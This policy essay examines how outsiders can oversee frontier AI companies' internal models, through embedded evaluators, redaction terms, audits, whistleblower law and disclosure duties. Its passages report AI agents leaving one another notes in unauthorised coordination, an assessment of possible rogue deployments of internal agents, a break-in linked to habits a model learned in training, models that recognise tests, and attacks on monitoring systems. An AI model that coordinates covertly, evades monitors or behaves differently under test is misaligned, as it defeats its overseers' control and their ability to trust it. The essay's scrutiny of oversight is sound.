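A large bank can hire validators from its competitors, because banks use similar methods and universities teach those methods. Far fewer people understand how to test a frontier model for deception or escape, and many of them already work for the companies that build such models. Employees who hold shares in the company also have a stake in whether the model passes, which is the conflict of interest SR 11-7 was meant to prevent.

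An internal team would have better access to a model than an outsider. The Federal Reserve points out that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a vendor's model, though it would have them for its own. An AI company's validators could likewise see the training records, system prompts and unreleased variants. That access helps only if they can also get something changed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards, so its influence depends on the leaders it is supposed to challenge.

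Banks allocate their validators' time according to each model's *materiality*. A model that affects a large portfolio or helps the bank meet a legal requirement gets a rigorous review, while one that matters little may just be identified and monitored. An AI company could do the same by reserving full validation for agents that can start training runs, change security settings or reach the internet. A model that summarises meetings would need much less. The company would still decide which models were material, as banks do under the 2026 guidance.

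## Bringing in an independent party

Bank validators, like the safety staff of an AI company, work for the organisation whose models they check. An outsider can criticise more freely but first needs access, and Kwon and Casper explain why regulators struggle to get it. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, demands information, judges whether the company complied and imposes a penalty if it did not. With an internal model, the process can stop at the first step. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power the company used in training, what the model can do and what staff do with it. The company holds those facts, and Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator cannot compel disclosure until it has shown that the law applies.

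Suppose an investor-funded laboratory trains a model and uses it only for its own research. A California official suspects the training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which would make the laboratory a frontier developer under SB 53. The laboratory says the training took 8 × 10²⁵. The official has no customers to ask, no product to test and no clear power to demand the training logs. New York's register would not help, because it relies on companies to come forward and does not list their models.

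Other fields avoid this circle by giving the regulator access from the start. Kwon and Casper mention nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and drug trials, where a company must submit its protocol before testing begins. In AI, outsiders have so far gained access mainly when companies invited them. An invited evaluator does not have to prove jurisdiction, but the company can set the conditions of access.

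### Evaluation by invitation

Outsiders had very little power in the earliest evaluations. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR says it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had tested early versions under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that the findings would influence a release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, went much further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used AI and how they monitored it. METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful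 actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious countermeasures. It expected that to change substantially within months. By May, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes. This involved unauthorised coordination of the kind METR was worried about, though it was not a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

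The exercise assessed companies instead of products, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone released a model, so it avoids the jurisdiction problem and the lack of a release date. However, METR acknowledges that the pilot was not built to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. If Meta had done so, readers would have seen a report on three companies and not known that a fourth had withdrawn.

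### Who chooses the evaluators

The company being evaluated usually chooses its evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, particularly without agreed standards or legislation. OpenAI also approves individual evaluators. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic.

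Direct payment is less of a problem than it might seem. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no fee from the companies, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce and its staff also take no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

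An unpaid evaluator still needs access from the company, and METR openly acknowledges that this affected its work. Its need for good working relationships was one reason it offered companies a silent exit, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

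In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for accountants, who would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

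By that standard the objection is hard to answer, but METR's published work is some evidence against it. METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026, once for the quality of their evidence and once for understating how fast research was accelerating. Its staff's friendships did not prevent either criticism, though outsiders cannot tell what METR decided not to write.

The case for independence is weakest for Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to specialist consulting than to independent inspection.

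A regulator could choose the evaluators instead. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office, and a state could fund evaluations the same way, so that no company selected or paid its own evaluators. The state would still have to find people who could do the work. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. At that rate, six companies would need only 36 evaluators, but few people have the skills, and the companies compete for them. Reuters reports that negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but leave fewer experts available to each laboratory.

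The Carnegie study of SB 53 illustrates how few people work in this field. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Rules like these reduce conflicts of interest but exclude some of the few people who are qualified.

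Better tests could ease the shortage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, readers rely less on the first team's judgement and friendships.

### What the evaluators can see

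Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is inadequate. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before the final version exists. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

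An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company, alongside its staff. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access", and by mid-October six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Before that, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by testing Claude as a customer. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

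Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme the company announced in November appeared much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its team can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has never released, and read selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts. The team can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

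Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, four-month project. Apollo's team will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. These are good questions given the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI attributes partly to habits its research model acquired in training.

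An evaluator with a defined assignment may miss a problem that nobody thought to include in it. In the Hugging Face case, one team at OpenAI knew in May that agents were leaving notes, and the responders let the test continue on 27 June. An evaluator who was reading alignment evaluations at the time might have learned of neither, but one with an employee's access might have seen the internal messages or heard colleagues discuss them.

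Evaluators can't easily publish what employees tell them informally. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot use information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, OpenAI can decline to confirm this. Apollo Research can then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from claims by mistaken employees, and a false attestation would be on record, but the rule also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

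Independent evaluations take staff time, and companies might object that this slows research down. METR thanked employees at all four companies for the substantial effort they put into its pilot. But an evaluation should slow research far less than a waiting period would, because an evaluator who reads logs and questions engineers does not stop anyone from using the model. Companies would have a stronger objection if they had to halt work until the evaluators finished.

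### Who can hold back a report

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. By October, Reuters reported, both companies had sought significant control over publication in their negotiations with evaluators. The companies feared that the evaluators' embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

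The resulting terms let evaluators publish but let the companies remove information. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI can ask its evaluators to redact confidential material and delay publication.

| Evaluation | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
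| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | Any of its non-public information; it could also withdraw silently | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; employees' statements that OpenAI does not confirm | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |
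| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The restriction on Transluce matters most for internal deployment. Transluce can test a model that only OpenAI's staff use, but must leave the results out of its public report. The full version goes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which may act on it. Regulators and the public will not learn from Transluce how that model behaved. OpenAI has not imposed the same limit on all its evaluators, since Apollo Research plans a public report that covers internal deployment.

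METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from an assessment even without a veto. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought AI itself was the most likely cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers know that they cannot check the conclusion.

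Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if competitors could learn from the evidence how to automate research, publishing it would speed up the development that METR was concerned about. But a company could use the same argument to withhold nearly anything about how it uses its internal models. A source told Reuters that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

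Evaluators can take precautions against leaks. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures make it safer to share secrets with evaluators, but they do not help readers judge a redacted report. Readers would need somebody with no stake in the company to read the unredacted version. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in other high-stakes fields already verify confidential information without making it public, although this requires secure facilities and staff who understand the material.

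### What follows a bad finding

In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report and published a second review covering the expected changes.

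A review should work this way when the dispute is about a document. The next disagreement was about the models themselves. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

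The public statement was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but a reader would not have guessed that the company's own estimate was so close to two. The difference mattered because Anthropic treats a certain degree of acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view in November, nearly four months after 15 July. Its disagreement had no automatic consequence, because Anthropic's policy lets the company's own executives decide whether an assessment is adequate.

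At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but this process gives it no power to stop a test or withdraw a model.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can refer their findings to an agency with legal powers. Even with those advantages, the OCC's examiners failed to prevent JPMorgan's losses. An embedded evaluator's main power is to publish its findings and to say publicly if the company ends the arrangement.

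Kwon and Casper suggest firmer penalties for breaking the rules on internal use, including fines that rise with a company's revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its internal use complies. A release ban would put heavy pressure on a company that depends on new products, but it wouldn't affect one that plans no releases. For a company like Safe Superintelligence, personal liability would probably be more effective. All of these penalties depend on somebody detecting the breach, which again requires access.

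### Audits by law and by agreement

An evaluator such as METR tests models and judges how dangerous they are. An auditor usually checks only whether a company has done what a standard or its own policy requires. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This solves part of the jurisdiction problem because any company that counts as a large developer must have the audit, whether or not anyone suspects a breach.

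Suppose a company's framework requires a committee to approve every internal agent with access to the training systems. The company has 400 such agents, and the auditor examines a random sample of 50. Three (6%) have no record of approval, which suggests that about 24 of the 400 lack one. A state official who has only the company's summary would probably never discover this. With the audit, the official knows which rule the company broke and roughly how often.

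However, a compliance audit can be no stricter than the rules it checks against, and the company writes those rules. The audit is also retrospective, so a company could start using a dangerous agent in February and not hear the auditor's criticism until many months later. The audit would still discourage carelessness if the company expected to have to produce its records.

Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. If an audit took six specialists a year at $500,000 each, it would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Employees' time and extra security would add to that, but the share would be far smaller for the largest developers. The Illinois duty does not apply to start-ups with little revenue, for which the same bill would be a serious burden.

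The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

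Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have a common standard to apply. Until then, each company and its auditor may have to agree on what to examine. How much a company must do to keep the pledge is also uncertain. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's November agreements satisfy the Accord, although he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. If he is right, a company can keep its pledge to the White House through an arrangement that withholds results on some internal models from the public.

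The Accord starts a year earlier than the Illinois law and reaches further, including Nvidia, which is better known for its chips than for its models. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking the law. The Illinois audit will therefore be the firmer check when it starts, unless Congress overrides it first.

### Employees who speak up

Even if the company has no agreement with an outside party, an employee can give a regulator the facts it needs to open a case. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

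The protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The responders who handled OpenAI's alert of 27 June would probably qualify, since dealing with such events was their job. An engineer who maintained the software service and noticed the agents' notes might not qualify. A contractor or an embedded evaluator would not, because the Act protects only employees of the developer.

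California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. It would help the engineer if OpenAI had broken a rule. But much of what is alarming about internal models is legal, and the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. Someone outside the safety team who sees a serious danger but no breach therefore has the least protection. Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent whistleblower provisions.

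A wider definition of who is protected would cost little and would reveal no trade secrets to competitors, since the employee would be speaking to the state. But it would not make whistleblowing reliable. Kwon and Casper point out that an insider has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and risk their career despite the legal protection. The number of potential witnesses may also fall as AI does more of the work. Any of the several employees running an experiment can object to it, but an employee who supervises hundreds of agents may be the only person who knows what happened.

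### Reporting how AI builds AI

A regulator would not have to wait for a whistleblower if companies had to report routinely on their internal use of AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a duty in October 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) says in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the group's framework would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving federal officials a closer look at a practice they now know about mainly from the companies' own announcements.

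The subject is well chosen, because research on the next model is the internal use that outsiders are least likely to notice. A useful report might state how many agents work on research, which of them can start training runs, and how much of the computing budget they control. It would be less useful if each company could pick its own measure. Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026 is comparable with a rival's only if both companies define "led" the same way. The dispute over "not yet by a factor of 2" also suggests that someone with access to the underlying data should check the answers.

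Toh (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that disclosure is not enough and calls for safeguards that cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Without such safeguards, a company that accurately reports a dangerous practice can continue it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues put evidence first. Their Carnegie study warns that premature rules could lock in ineffective policies while delay could leave society exposed, and it recommends ensuring that governments receive enough information about serious incidents. The two positions are compatible if lawmakers use the evidence to decide which internal uses need a binding limit, but they conflict if the evidence takes years to collect, because companies' internal use of AI is changing within months.

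State governments could also make better use of the reports they already receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A company sends its internal-use summaries to each state separately, so an official who could see them all might notice if it had told two states different things. Smaller states could also draw on New York's expertise instead of hiring their own specialists. The platform would be attractive to hackers because it would hold sensitive material from several AI companies. That risk is a reason to share only summaries and audit findings, and to leave model weights and detailed security plans with the company, where an inspector can examine them on site.
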